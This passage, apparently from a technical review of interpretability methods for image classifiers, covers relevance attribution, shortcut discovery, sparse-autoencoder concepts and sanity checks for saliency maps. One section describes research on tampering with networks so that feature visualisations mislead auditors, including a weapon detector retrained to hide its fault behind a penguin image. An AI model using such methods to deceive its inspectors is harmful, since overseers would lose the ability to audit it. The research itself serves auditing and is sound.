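Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet also sets every activation but one to zero. But it starts from the channel's activation, so its picture shows what activated the channel even if the label did not depend on it, as with the text on the car in their example. CRP starts from the class score. If the rules conserve relevance, the values in a channel's map add up to that channel's share of the score, and the maps for all channels in a layer add up to the ordinary map.

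Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary map mainly highlighted the head, but maps for this classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the bird. The separate maps for individual channels were more informative. Channels for a red spot and for black eyes were relevant at the head, two channels for dots at the body, and another for elongated dots and stripes at the wings. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The red-spot channel was also relevant at the tail, where the feathers had a red stripe.

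The same procedure can show which lower channels influence a given channel. In a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues used a photograph of a bee-eater to examine a channel that they called "animal on branch". The lower channels that influenced it most included some for wood and some for colourful feathers. This suggests that the channel was responding to both the branch and the bird in this photograph. Dataset examples of birds on branches cannot show whether a channel responds to both or to only one of them.

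### Most relevant, not most active

The names of these channels came from looking at example images. These are usually the images that activate a channel most strongly, but Achtibat and colleagues choose the images in which the channel was most relevant to a class, which they call *relevance maximisation*. They also use CRP to mask each image so that only the part that made the channel relevant remains visible.

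The basic LRP rule shows why the two choices differ. The relevance of neuron j is

R_j = a_j · Σ_k (w_jk / z_k) · R_k

Activation is one factor in this product, and the other depends on what the layers above did with the signal, which varies with the image and the class. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in one image and 4 in another, and the second factor is 0.1 for the first image and 0.5 for the second. The relevance is then 1 and 2, so the image with the lower activation is the better example of how the network uses the neuron. If the neuron fed the class score directly through a fixed positive weight, with no constant term, ranking the images by activation or by relevance would give the same order. The rankings differ because there are usually more layers between the neuron and the class score.

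In one case, the attribution map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The images that most activated the relevant channels suggested that the channels responded to white strokes. The images in which those channels had the highest relevance showed more specifically that the network used them to detect white strokes in written characters.

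Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant. The channel helped the network recognise whistles, mops, screws and can openers, because many photographs in those classes had similar watermarks. But it also responded to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, which are valid evidence for "puma" and "spider web". Deleting the channel would therefore remove a shortcut for some classes but also useful evidence for others.

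Channels with similar activations can even have opposite effects. Four channels in another VGG-16 network all responded to buttons or keys. Two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the class "remote control", while one for typical laptop keys counted against it. These effects were nearly reversed for "laptop computer". From the activations alone, someone might have concluded that the channels were redundant.

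Relevance maximisation, however, shows only what a channel does for a chosen class, so it can leave out inputs that excite the channel strongly but do not affect that class. Activation is still the better criterion for describing everything the channel responds to.

### From many maps to a statement about a class

It is also possible to begin with image-specific maps and arrive at a general conclusion. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, do this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

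1. Compute an LRP map for each image of a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, a method that looks for sets of items with strong similarities inside each set and weak ones between sets.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to see whether some groups are clearly separate, and give those to a person to inspect.

The analysis groups the maps, not the photographs, so two horse pictures that look alike can fall into different groups if the classifier relied on different parts of them.

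The best-known result concerns horses in the PASCAL VOC collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small edge patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The accuracy scores did not reveal a problem. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 per cent for the network.

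LRP maps showed that the deep network relied on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a corner of the image containing a copyright tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped this classifier from recognising the horse, and adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made it label the picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the deep network.

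Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the tag by looking at individual maps. SpRAy then found it, with no information about what to look for, by sorting the maps into four groups. One group contained maps of horses and riders, another hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, and two the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. They count these as four strategies, but the last two are the same shortcut in different places. The clustering is evidently sensitive to position, so it may be worse at finding a shortcut that has no fixed place, such as a colour.

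SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes had missed. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the empty margins by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip of sky, and one group of maps showed the network using the strip as evidence. Filling the margins differently strongly affected the network's output.

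Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, use a vision-language model to inspect the maps. They black out the parts of a photograph that a Grad-CAM map marks as unimportant. The vision-language model then describes what is left and scores from 0 to 5 how well it supports the predicted label. They summarise the classifier by counting high and low scores for right and wrong predictions.

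On 200 images, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.54 with the researchers' scores, while the researchers' scores correlated at 0.71 with each other. The method also gave more warnings for classifiers trained on cat pictures with a red dot added. Its scores depend on whether the label fits the visible region, so it could easily miss a shortcut that lies on the object itself.

### Learned features instead of channels

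A channel is not always a good unit of explanation, because the same channel can respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the activations of a layer as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x ≈ Σ_i a_i v_i + b

Here x is the layer's list of activations, v_i is the direction that represents feature i, a_i is the strength of that feature in this image, and b is a constant. Most of the a_i are zero. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a user selects patches of a photograph, and the autoencoder finds other images with similar features.

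Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, object that research on such features has concentrated on what they represent and neglected how they affect predictions. They studied CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "cabbage butterfly". Their autoencoder has 30,000 features, of which at most 64 are active in any image. For each one they estimate how much the similarity y between the image and the text would drop if the feature were absent:

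R_j ≈ a_j · ∂y/∂a_j

The Logit Lens, a common technique, compares the feature's direction with the text. It gives the same number for every photograph, so a feature can get a high value even if it is absent from the photograph in question, whereas R_j is zero in that case.

Dreyer and colleagues use these numbers to search for unexpected behaviour in two ways. They look for features that are highly relevant to a prediction but whose typical images do not match any expected label. They also flag a feature if its relevance in a new image is more than three standard deviations above its average. They found hundreds of surprising features, linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns, writing in the picture and peculiarities of the dataset. In a CLIP-based classifier of skin lesions, they found background features, and correcting for them made the classifier more robust.

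The analysis uses CLIP's final summary of the image, which doesn't record positions, so the numbers show what mattered but not where it appeared. According to *ConEx* (2026), locating concepts within an image is still an open problem for vision transformers.

A single number for each feature also cannot show which features can substitute for each other in supporting a prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore look for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased from the network's internal representation. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction.

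Suppose the network that detects a bicycle from two wheels and handlebars outputs "bicycle" whenever its score is at least 3. For an image with all three parts, the abductive explanations are "both wheels" and "the handlebars". The contrastive explanations are "the left wheel and the handlebars" and "the right wheel and the handlebars". These sets show that the handlebars are a backup, which removing one part at a time did not show.

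Canizales and colleagues applied the method to CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 and counted how often each explanation occurred across a collection of images. A few short explanations covered most of the images. The concept "harbour" was sufficient by itself for some correctly labelled ships, as was "forest" for some deer, which suggests that the surroundings can be enough for the label.

The result depends on several approximations. The concepts come from a list of phrases that CLIP converts into directions, and for the other two networks, a linear map also connects their representations to CLIP's. Erasing one concept can also alter others. To avoid testing every combination, the method assumes that restoring a concept never changes a prediction away from the original answer.

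### A network in which both parts add up

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these approximations by changing the network itself. They want each class score to be exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and each concept activation to be exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions.

They start with B-cos layers, which have no constant terms and use a different rule from the ReLU. For a list of weights w with length 1, the output is

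(w · x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights, so for B greater than 1 a poor match weakens the output. With B = 2 and the weights (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which 1.8 comes from the first number and 3.2 from the second. The input (5, 0) is just as long but has a cosine of 0.6, which reduces its weighted sum of 3 to an output of 1.8.

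Such a layer computes a weighted sum of its input, with weights that depend on that input. A stack of these layers therefore also computes a weighted sum of the pixels, so its output can be divided exactly among them.

The next step is to insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers. In most methods the autoencoder is an observer, and whatever it fails to reconstruct can still influence the label. In FaCT the later layers receive only the reconstruction, so everything they use has passed through the concepts. The encoder has no constant terms either, which keeps the second sum exact:

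class score = Σ_k (contribution of concept k)

activation of concept k = Σ_p (contribution of pixel p)

In a photograph of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow in an early layer contributed 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" score, and a second map shows which pixels activated the concept. A later layer has a concept for wheels, which other classes share. The design works with convolutional networks and vision transformers, so it can also show what a transformer detected and where, but only if the transformer was built this way.

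Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also had to check that each concept means the same thing in different images. Earlier tests compared concepts with object parts that people had outlined, but the network had also learned concepts that nobody had outlined, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. They instead use DINOv2, a separate vision model. For each image, they average the features DINOv2 computes for the pixels, giving more weight to pixels that contributed to the concept. They then measure how similar these averages are across images and subtract the result for a random concept. By this measure, their concepts were more consistent than earlier ones. The measure depends on how DINOv2 represents images, but people in a user study also found the concepts easier to interpret. Accuracy on ImageNet remained competitive.

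As the bicycle network example showed, exact sums cannot be used to predict what would happen if a concept were missing. The weights depend on the input, so removing the yellow paint would not necessarily lower the score by 4.3 per cent.

### Errors from both parts

A combined explanation can go wrong in two places. "The floppy ear raised the Labrador score" is true only if the channel responds to floppy ears and also raised the score. If each claim were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only 64 per cent of the time. The combination may also look more convincing than either part, because it gives the viewer a complete account.

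CRP is open to this objection because it inherits the assumptions of LRP, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing examples by relevance makes them fit the decision better, but an error in LRP can then affect both the choice of examples and the map, making them consistent with each other but wrong.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* answers both parts of the objection. To check what channels mean, the researchers had generated pictures without a learned prior, looked at images that activated each channel to different degrees, and used a diversity term to search for other facets. Many channels in GoogLeNet passed these checks, though some responded to mixtures. The paper adds that a description of a channel can be useful even if the channel is not a perfect detector.

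They argue that attribution is more reliable over short steps. The relationship between neighbouring layers is almost linear, so dividing a response among the channels just below it involves little guesswork. Over longer distances, they found attribution to high-level features much more consistent than attribution to pixels. This is a reasonable argument for explaining a score by features such as ears and snouts before going down to pixels, but the finding about longer distances rests on their experience with one network.

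A combined explanation is easier to test because it identifies a particular unit as well as a place. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a set of similar-looking examples does not show that a feature affects the output, and that showing this requires changing the feature and observing the result. Achtibat and colleagues did this with the photograph of the safe by switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and recording the network's confidence. The channels had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without them.

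## Can a preferred input explain a single decision?

Achtibat and colleagues knew that the watermark channels had helped with the photograph of the safe because they had first traced that photograph's score. It is tempting to skip this step. Google's generated dumbbells had arms attached, so if the same network labels a photograph of a weightlifter "dumbbell", one might conclude that it did so because of the arms. The reasoning goes like this:

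1. The preferred input for "dumbbell" contains arms.
2. This photograph contains arms and has a high "dumbbell" score.
3. Therefore the arms raised the score of this photograph.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the photograph excites the output by the same route as the preferred input. The two images would have to activate roughly the same hidden units, and those units would have to pass their signal on to the score. This assumption was false in the bicycle example, where one image got its whole score from the handlebars although the preferred input showed two wheels. That network was invented, but *Don't trust your eyes* tests the assumption on real classifiers.

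### A circuit with two routes

*Don't trust your eyes* calls a visualisation method unreliable if somebody can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant data. The researchers showed that this is possible by adding a "fooling circuit" to Inception-V1, which is another name for GoogLeNet. In their example, the network already has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They add a small classifier, E, which looks at the image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from activation maximisation. Three more units combine the signals:

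B = relu(D − kE)

C = relu(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose it is 100:

| Input | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Generated image of a donut | 15 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit during activation maximisation, so the search follows the donut unit's gradient and produces an image of a donut. The classifier E can easily tell the two kinds of input apart because the search starts from noise and its images look unlike photographs at every stage. In a separate test, E classified 99.49 per cent of the images correctly, and it was equally accurate without the random shifts and rotations that the search normally uses.

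The researchers then gave every class output its own copy of the circuit and shuffled the pictures so that each output showed the preferred input of a class 100 places away in the list. The network's ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, falling from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. They could also make an output display the *Mona Lisa* by replacing D with a filter that contained the painting.

Another version works without a classifier, because generated images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The researchers gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only at higher activation levels. All 512 units in one hidden layer then had nearly the same preferred input, although the network's accuracy did not change.

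Anyone who used these pictures to explain a label would be wrong about almost every photograph. However, both versions add parts to the network that someone inspecting its structure could find.

### Hiding a feature by retraining

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, retrain a network's existing weights without changing its structure. Broadly, the retraining changes how a unit responds to the unnatural images that the search for a preferred input passes through, but keeps its response to photographs about the same. They used this method on a ResNet-50 to make the visualisation of its "wolf spider" output show the eyes and spotted fur of a Dalmatian. The output could still tell wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly, and the network's overall accuracy fell only from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent.

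The ResNet-50 picture contained recognisable pieces of the Dalmatian photograph but not its whole composition. The method also lowered accuracy. In a test on 16 networks of different sizes, accuracy fell by about 51 per cent in the smallest and by 2 to 5 per cent in the widest.

A weapon detector shows how this could mislead someone about a single decision. Bareeva and colleagues built the detector on CLIP and deliberately gave it wrong labels, so that it classified assault rifles as "non-weapon". Before retraining, the preferred input for the relevant feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who traced a wrong "non-weapon" label back to this feature would discover the fault. After retraining, the preferred input looked like a gentoo penguin. The detector still called every assault rifle a non-weapon, and it still recognised 98.04 per cent of other weapons, compared with 99.30 per cent before.

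In this scenario, the attribution would correctly identify the feature that mattered, but the auditor would mistake that feature for a penguin detector. The explanation would look convincing because a penguin is a good reason to say "non-weapon". Combining a map with a preferred input does not help if the preferred input is false.

A preferred input that does not match the dataset examples is a warning sign. The retraining preserves the response to photographs, so the images that most activate the feature should stay much the same. Of the top 100 test images for the rifle feature, about 91 were the same before and after retraining, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider output, about 72 were the same, although a Dalmatian ranked first.

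Agreement between the preferred input and the dataset examples is weaker evidence. Bareeva and colleagues report that Nanfack and colleagues had already shown that retraining can change which real images activate a unit most, so someone trying to deceive an auditor could tamper with the dataset examples too.

### Photographs and generated images in an ordinary network

Most networks contain no such tricks, so it matters more whether the premise holds for an ordinary one. *Don't trust your eyes* tests it on an unaltered Inception-V1. If a generated image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units on the way to the output as a photograph of a cat.

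The researchers picked ten classes at random and generated ten images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. For each layer, they measured the similarity of two images' activations by Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest. They rescaled the scores so that 1 was the average similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 was that of two photographs from different classes. They left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

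Through the first two thirds of the layers, the generated images scored roughly 0. In many of these layers, a photograph of a cat was no more similar to a generated cat than to a photograph of a flower or a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a generated cat might have odd colours but a normal face, but the difference continued into the middle layers, where earlier research had found units that respond to parts of objects.

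An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain why generated images score badly. The researchers measured the similarity of photographs in two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains no ImageNet classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class were still far more similar than a photograph and a generated image, except in the last few layers. However, generated images may be more unusual than anything in NINCO, so their unusualness might still explain the result.

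The researchers conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong, because their test compares activations rather than contributions to the class score, and many of the activations in a layer have little to do with the label. Two photographs of cats may be similar partly because both show a sofa, which a generated cat image lacks. The comparison also depends on position, so an image with cat faces scattered across it could be rated as dissimilar to a photograph even if each face activated the same channels as a real one. Comparing how much each channel contributed to the class score would better test whether the network processes generated and natural images in the same way.

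Still, the result shows that we can't assume generated images and real photographs are processed along the same route, at least with this network and this way of generating images. Newer methods might do better. VITAL, for example, adjusts its images until their activations resemble those of real photographs. It would probably score higher, but partly because it is optimised for something close to what the test measures.

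*Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges that a good score would not prove much either. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would pass the test, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

### What a maximum leaves open

A theorem in *Don't trust your eyes* shows that a better search would not remove the problem. Suppose a user knows exactly which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses, knows what those responses are, and wants to predict the response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint between the two responses is never wrong by more than half the range. No other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user also knows that the function is a neural network, piecewise linear, or monotonic.

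An example with a single pixel between 0 and 1 shows why:

f(x) = relu(2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − relu(1 − 2x)

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But f is 0 and g is 1 at x = 0.5. From the two extremes alone, the user can't tell whether a half-bright pixel produces no response or the full response.

Stronger assumptions about the function help only in some cases. If the function is constant or is a straight line with one input, the extremes are enough to predict every response. If it changes slowly enough, the user can at least tell whether a new response will be closer to the highest or the lowest. But when pixels have fixed limits, the extremes may not be enough to predict even a weighted sum of several pixels. Each pixel goes to one of its limits, which shows the sign of its weight but not the size. A penalty on large pixel values can solve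 this problem for a weighted sum. In the three-pixel example, it made the preferred input a copy of the weights.

The theorem is about predicting a score, but someone explaining a decision already knows the score. Even with the score, a preferred input does not determine how much each pixel contributed. For pixels between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ both reach their highest value at (1, 1) and their lowest at (0, 0). Both also give the image (0.5, 0.5) a score of 1. Yet each pixel contributes half of that score in the first function, while pixel 2 contributes nothing in the second.

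This is a worst-case result, and the researchers leave open how often trained classifiers behave this way. They note, however, that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce. People can still predict particular units correctly from preferred inputs, as some experiments have found, but the theorem shows that the pictures alone cannot guarantee this.

### Units with several meanings

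Springenberg and colleagues argue that no single image can represent a unit in a higher layer, and their argument also applies here. They even wrote that no single image maximally activates such a unit. This can't be literally true, because a continuous function of pixel values with fixed limits always reaches its maximum at some image. A search therefore returns an image whether or not it is representative, and the image doesn't show which other inputs would also have activated the unit.

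The problem is worse when a unit responds to unrelated inputs. The standard example is the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Suppose this unit helped raise a photograph's "sports car" score, and its preferred input showed a cat's face. The unit may have responded to the body of the car, but someone who saw the cat's face could plausibly conclude that the network had mistaken the headlights for eyes.

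The diversity term can reveal that the unit responds to cars as well as cats. Looking at the photograph will then usually show which of the two activated the unit, but not if the photograph shows a cat sitting on a car. In that case, one has to trace the unit's activation back to the pixels of this photograph, which no collection of preferred inputs can do.

Looking at combinations of units instead of single ones does not automatically solve the problem. Olah and colleagues found that random combinations often seemed to have a clear meaning, but less often than single units did.

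### What would have lowered the score

A decision also depends on evidence against the label, and a preferred input shows this evidence poorly. In the three-pixel example, the preferred input was (3, −2, 1), and the negative value meant that pixel 2 counted against the class. If pixel values cannot go below zero, the search gives (3, 0, 1) instead, and pixel 2 is blank, as it would be if the network ignored it.

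*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) uses bananas and ducks to explain why this matters. A duck's bill can look like a banana, so a useful banana unit needs something to stop it from responding to ducks. The unit's preferred input shows a banana but doesn't show what stops the response to ducks.

Searching for the image that gives the lowest response has two drawbacks. After a ReLU, later layers receive the same value whether a hidden unit was slightly or strongly inhibited. The lowest-scoring images are also hard to interpret. In the first layer of Inception-V1, they look roughly like the preferred images with the colours reversed, but in later layers the two seem unrelated. The first drawback doesn't apply to class scores, which go to the softmax instead of a ReLU, but their lowest-scoring images may be just as hard to interpret.

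Hamblin and colleagues therefore study *maximally tense images*, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For a given image, they apply gradient times input to the activations a_i of an earlier layer, and add up the positive and negative contributions to the unit's response f separately:

E⁺ = Σ relu(a_i · ∂f/∂a_i)

E⁻ = Σ relu(−a_i · ∂f/∂a_i)

The banana unit's response is approximately E⁺ − E⁻. Both terms might be 0 for a picture of a blank wall and 8 for a duck's bill. The unit would respond to neither, but only the duck's bill contains opposing evidence that cancels out.

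Researchers studied a unit that detects curves, using images that both excited and inhibited it. In some images, one curve excited the unit and a curve elsewhere inhibited it, which a two-colour attribution map can show. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, so the map marked one region as the reason for both. To separate them, the researchers generated one image from the positive contributions and another from the negative ones. These generated images are specific to a single photograph because they are optimised for the contributions measured in that photograph, not for the unit's highest possible response.

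The method also has weaknesses. The difference E⁺ − E⁻ closely followed the class scores at most hidden layers, but not at the pixels. Some tense images may also be misleading. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting their patterns overlap (*superposition*). An unrelated feature may then excite a unit by accident while negative weights cancel the effect, so the image appears tense although it contains nothing relevant to the unit.

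### When a preferred input bears on a case

One defence of preferred inputs is that a deliberately altered network reveals little about an ordinary one. *Don't trust your eyes* partly supports this defence, describing such deception as rarely plausible and presenting the fooling circuit mainly as a proof of concept. The defence is convincing for a research group that trained the network itself, but much less so for a regulator examining a company's network. It also does not address the experiment on the unaltered Inception-V1.

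Using several generated images together with dataset examples solves more of these problems. Dataset examples are photographs, so the network processes them as it does other photographs, and they can reveal both mixed units and the manipulation in the weapon detector. But even a complete list of the inputs that excite a unit gives only the possible reasons for its activation, not which of them applied to the photograph in question.

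Others would say that the method was never meant for single decisions. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, write that activation maximisation helps people understand a network's general representation but "cannot explain the network's response to an individual image". *Feature Visualization* also treats attribution as a separate question. They are right, and they thereby concede that "this output prefers arms" does not imply "the arms caused this label". But this reply does not fully defend the general use of preferred inputs. If generated images activate an output through a pathway that photographs rarely activate, they are also a poor guide to how the network handles photographs in general.

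*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using generated images to explore a network, not to confirm conclusions about it. For a single photograph, this means treating the preferred input as a hypothesis to test, for instance by covering the weightlifter's arms.

A hidden unit's preferred input is more directly relevant once an attribution method has shown that the unit contributed to the score. It can then help to name what the unit detected, provided that dataset examples with a similar activation show the same thing. It is also more reliable when the unit behaves almost like a weighted sum, because a different pattern is then unlikely to have activated the unit.

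Preferred inputs can also suggest explanations that an attribution map cannot. Suppose the network fails to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. An attribution map cannot highlight arms that are not in the photograph, but the generated dumbbells include arms, which suggests that the network may have failed because the arms are missing. Adding an arm to the photograph would test this.

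## Does a map of important pixels describe the network or only the image?

An attribution map starts from the photograph whose label needs explaining, so it avoids the main weakness of a preferred input. But because the calculation includes the photograph, it could produce a convincing outline of a weightlifter while using very little information about why the network chose the label "dumbbell".

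One way to check is to keep the photograph the same and change something else the map should depend on. If a map shows what raised the "cat" score in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for the "dog" score should look different. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers should also change the map, since the resulting network has learned nothing about cats.

### Same photograph, different unit

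In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this kind of check on the deconvnet, the gradient map and a combination of the two that closely resembles guided backpropagation. All three methods work back to the pixels using records of how the network processed the photograph, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call *bottleneck information*. These records are the max-pooling switches and the ReLU masks, which mark the ReLUs that were on. The deconvnet uses only the switches, while the other two use both. Convolutional layers need no record because their filters are the same for every image.

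Using a photograph of a house, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept AlexNet's bottleneck information fixed and varied the starting signal. They started from the most active unit in a layer, then a random unit, then a random positive mixture of all the units. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the picture depends mainly on the bottleneck information and only weakly on the chosen unit.

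This weakens Zeiler and Fergus's use of the deconvnet to show what a channel responds to. They applied it to the nine images that activated the channel most, and those images reveal something about the channel even without the deconvnet. If the backward pass would produce much the same picture for another channel, the sharp lines in that picture are not evidence about this one. Their occlusion tests are better evidence because they don't use the backward pass.

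The bottleneck information, which consists of the switches and masks, contains a lot of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output together with this information. With both switches and masks, the reconstruction error was 15 per cent lower than with the switches alone and 46 per cent lower than with the masks alone. The switches and masks contain only positions and on-or-off states, not intensities. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare them to the phases in a Fourier transform, which preserve the edges of a photograph even when the strengths of the waves are random. MACO relies on the same fact to make its generated images recognisable.

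Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise and every step changes the switches and masks, so no photograph determines the result.

A map can also locate objects well without explaining a particular label. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave their maps to a segmentation program and compared its outlines with human ones on 4276 photographs. They scored each match by dividing the area the two outlines share by the total area they cover. With AlexNet, gradient maps scored 57 per cent, the deconvnet 48 per cent, and a fixed blurry blob 46 per cent. Yet only 215 of the 445 categories in these photographs were in the standard ImageNet training set. The gradient seems to mark whatever object stands out, even if the network has no label for it.

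### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, picked two class scores at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and calculated the distance between the maps for those two scores. Changing the class altered the gradient map far more than the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map for the top label changed significantly, but the other two maps stayed almost the same.

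This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that even the gradient map depended little on the chosen unit. Both results could be right, since Nie and colleagues compared maps pixel by pixel, while Mahendran and Vedaldi judged them by eye. Two grainy maps centred on the same dog can differ at nearly every pixel and still look alike. The distance between maps was also large in an untrained VGG-16, whose classes mean nothing, so a large distance does not show that the maps differ in an informative way.

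An invented network shows how guided backpropagation can produce a map that doesn't depend on the class. The network applies eight filters to two pixels, with a ReLU after each filter. The filters are two copies each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), one with an output weight of 1 and the other with −1. The two copies cancel, so the class score is 0 for every image.

For the image (2, 0), both copies of the filter (1, 1) and both copies of the filter (1, −1) are active, and the other filters are inactive. The input gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight. The copies cancel again, so the gradient is (0, 0), which is correct because no pixel affects the score. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative output weights and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the image.

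This works because a filter is on only if it points roughly in the same direction as the image, so adding up the active filters gives an approximate copy. Nie and colleagues prove that guided backpropagation also approximately returns the input image in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, whichever class one chooses. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, they estimate that about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The filters' small size is important. A fully connected network, in which every hidden unit sees the whole image, gave a worse copy with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

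The deconvnet lacks the ReLU masks that select the matching filters, so it produces noise in this simple network. Adding max-pooling makes its picture recognisable because the switches tend to select the same filters as the masks would. This would explain why Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet failed without switches.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. Filters that respond to edges stay off in plain areas, so much of the background disappears. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to the last convolutional layers and left the later layers random. The resulting picture looked almost the same as the one from the fully trained network. Guided backpropagation therefore reveals something about the network, namely which parts of the image get through its convolutional filters, but very little about why one label scored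 highest.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests. The weight test compares maps from a trained network with maps from the same network after some or all of its weights are replaced with random values. They randomised the layers either cumulatively, from the output down to the input, or one at a time. They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

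The label test uses a network trained on images whose labels have been shuffled, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". Training continued until the network's answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and on new images it does no better than chance. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels cannot be showing how digits relate to their labels.

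To measure how similar two maps were, they calculated the Spearman correlation of the pixel values, with and without their signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical maps. Finally, they compared the directions of edges in the two maps.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
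|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Changed, but still marked most of the digit |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | Signs changed almost at once, but the object remained visible | Signs changed, but the digit remained visible |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed the weight test, which is unsurprising because it multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. In one example, guided backpropagation produced almost identical pictures of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate age and for the same network with random weights, and a radiologist could have found either picture convincing.

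The mixed results for gradient times input and integrated gradients come from multiplying by the image. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the network's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of a gradient and found that the structure of the input still dominated. Someone who looks only at the bright shape could mistake such a map for an explanation. The information about the network is in the signs of the values, which are lost if the map shows absolute values.

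Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image without using a classifier. They show that even a plain gradient can act like an edge detector in a very simple convolutional network. Where the image is uniform, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. It changes at edges, where some ReLUs are on and others are off.

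One of their results needs a correction. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a bug in the code for guided backpropagation that kept the maps identical even when early layers were random. With their own code, the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer. The result therefore still holds for the later layers, which fits Nie and colleagues' finding that mainly the convolutional layers shape the picture.

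### Why relevance maps can lose the class

Sixt and colleagues also showed that the αβ-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and several related methods have the same problem as guided backpropagation.

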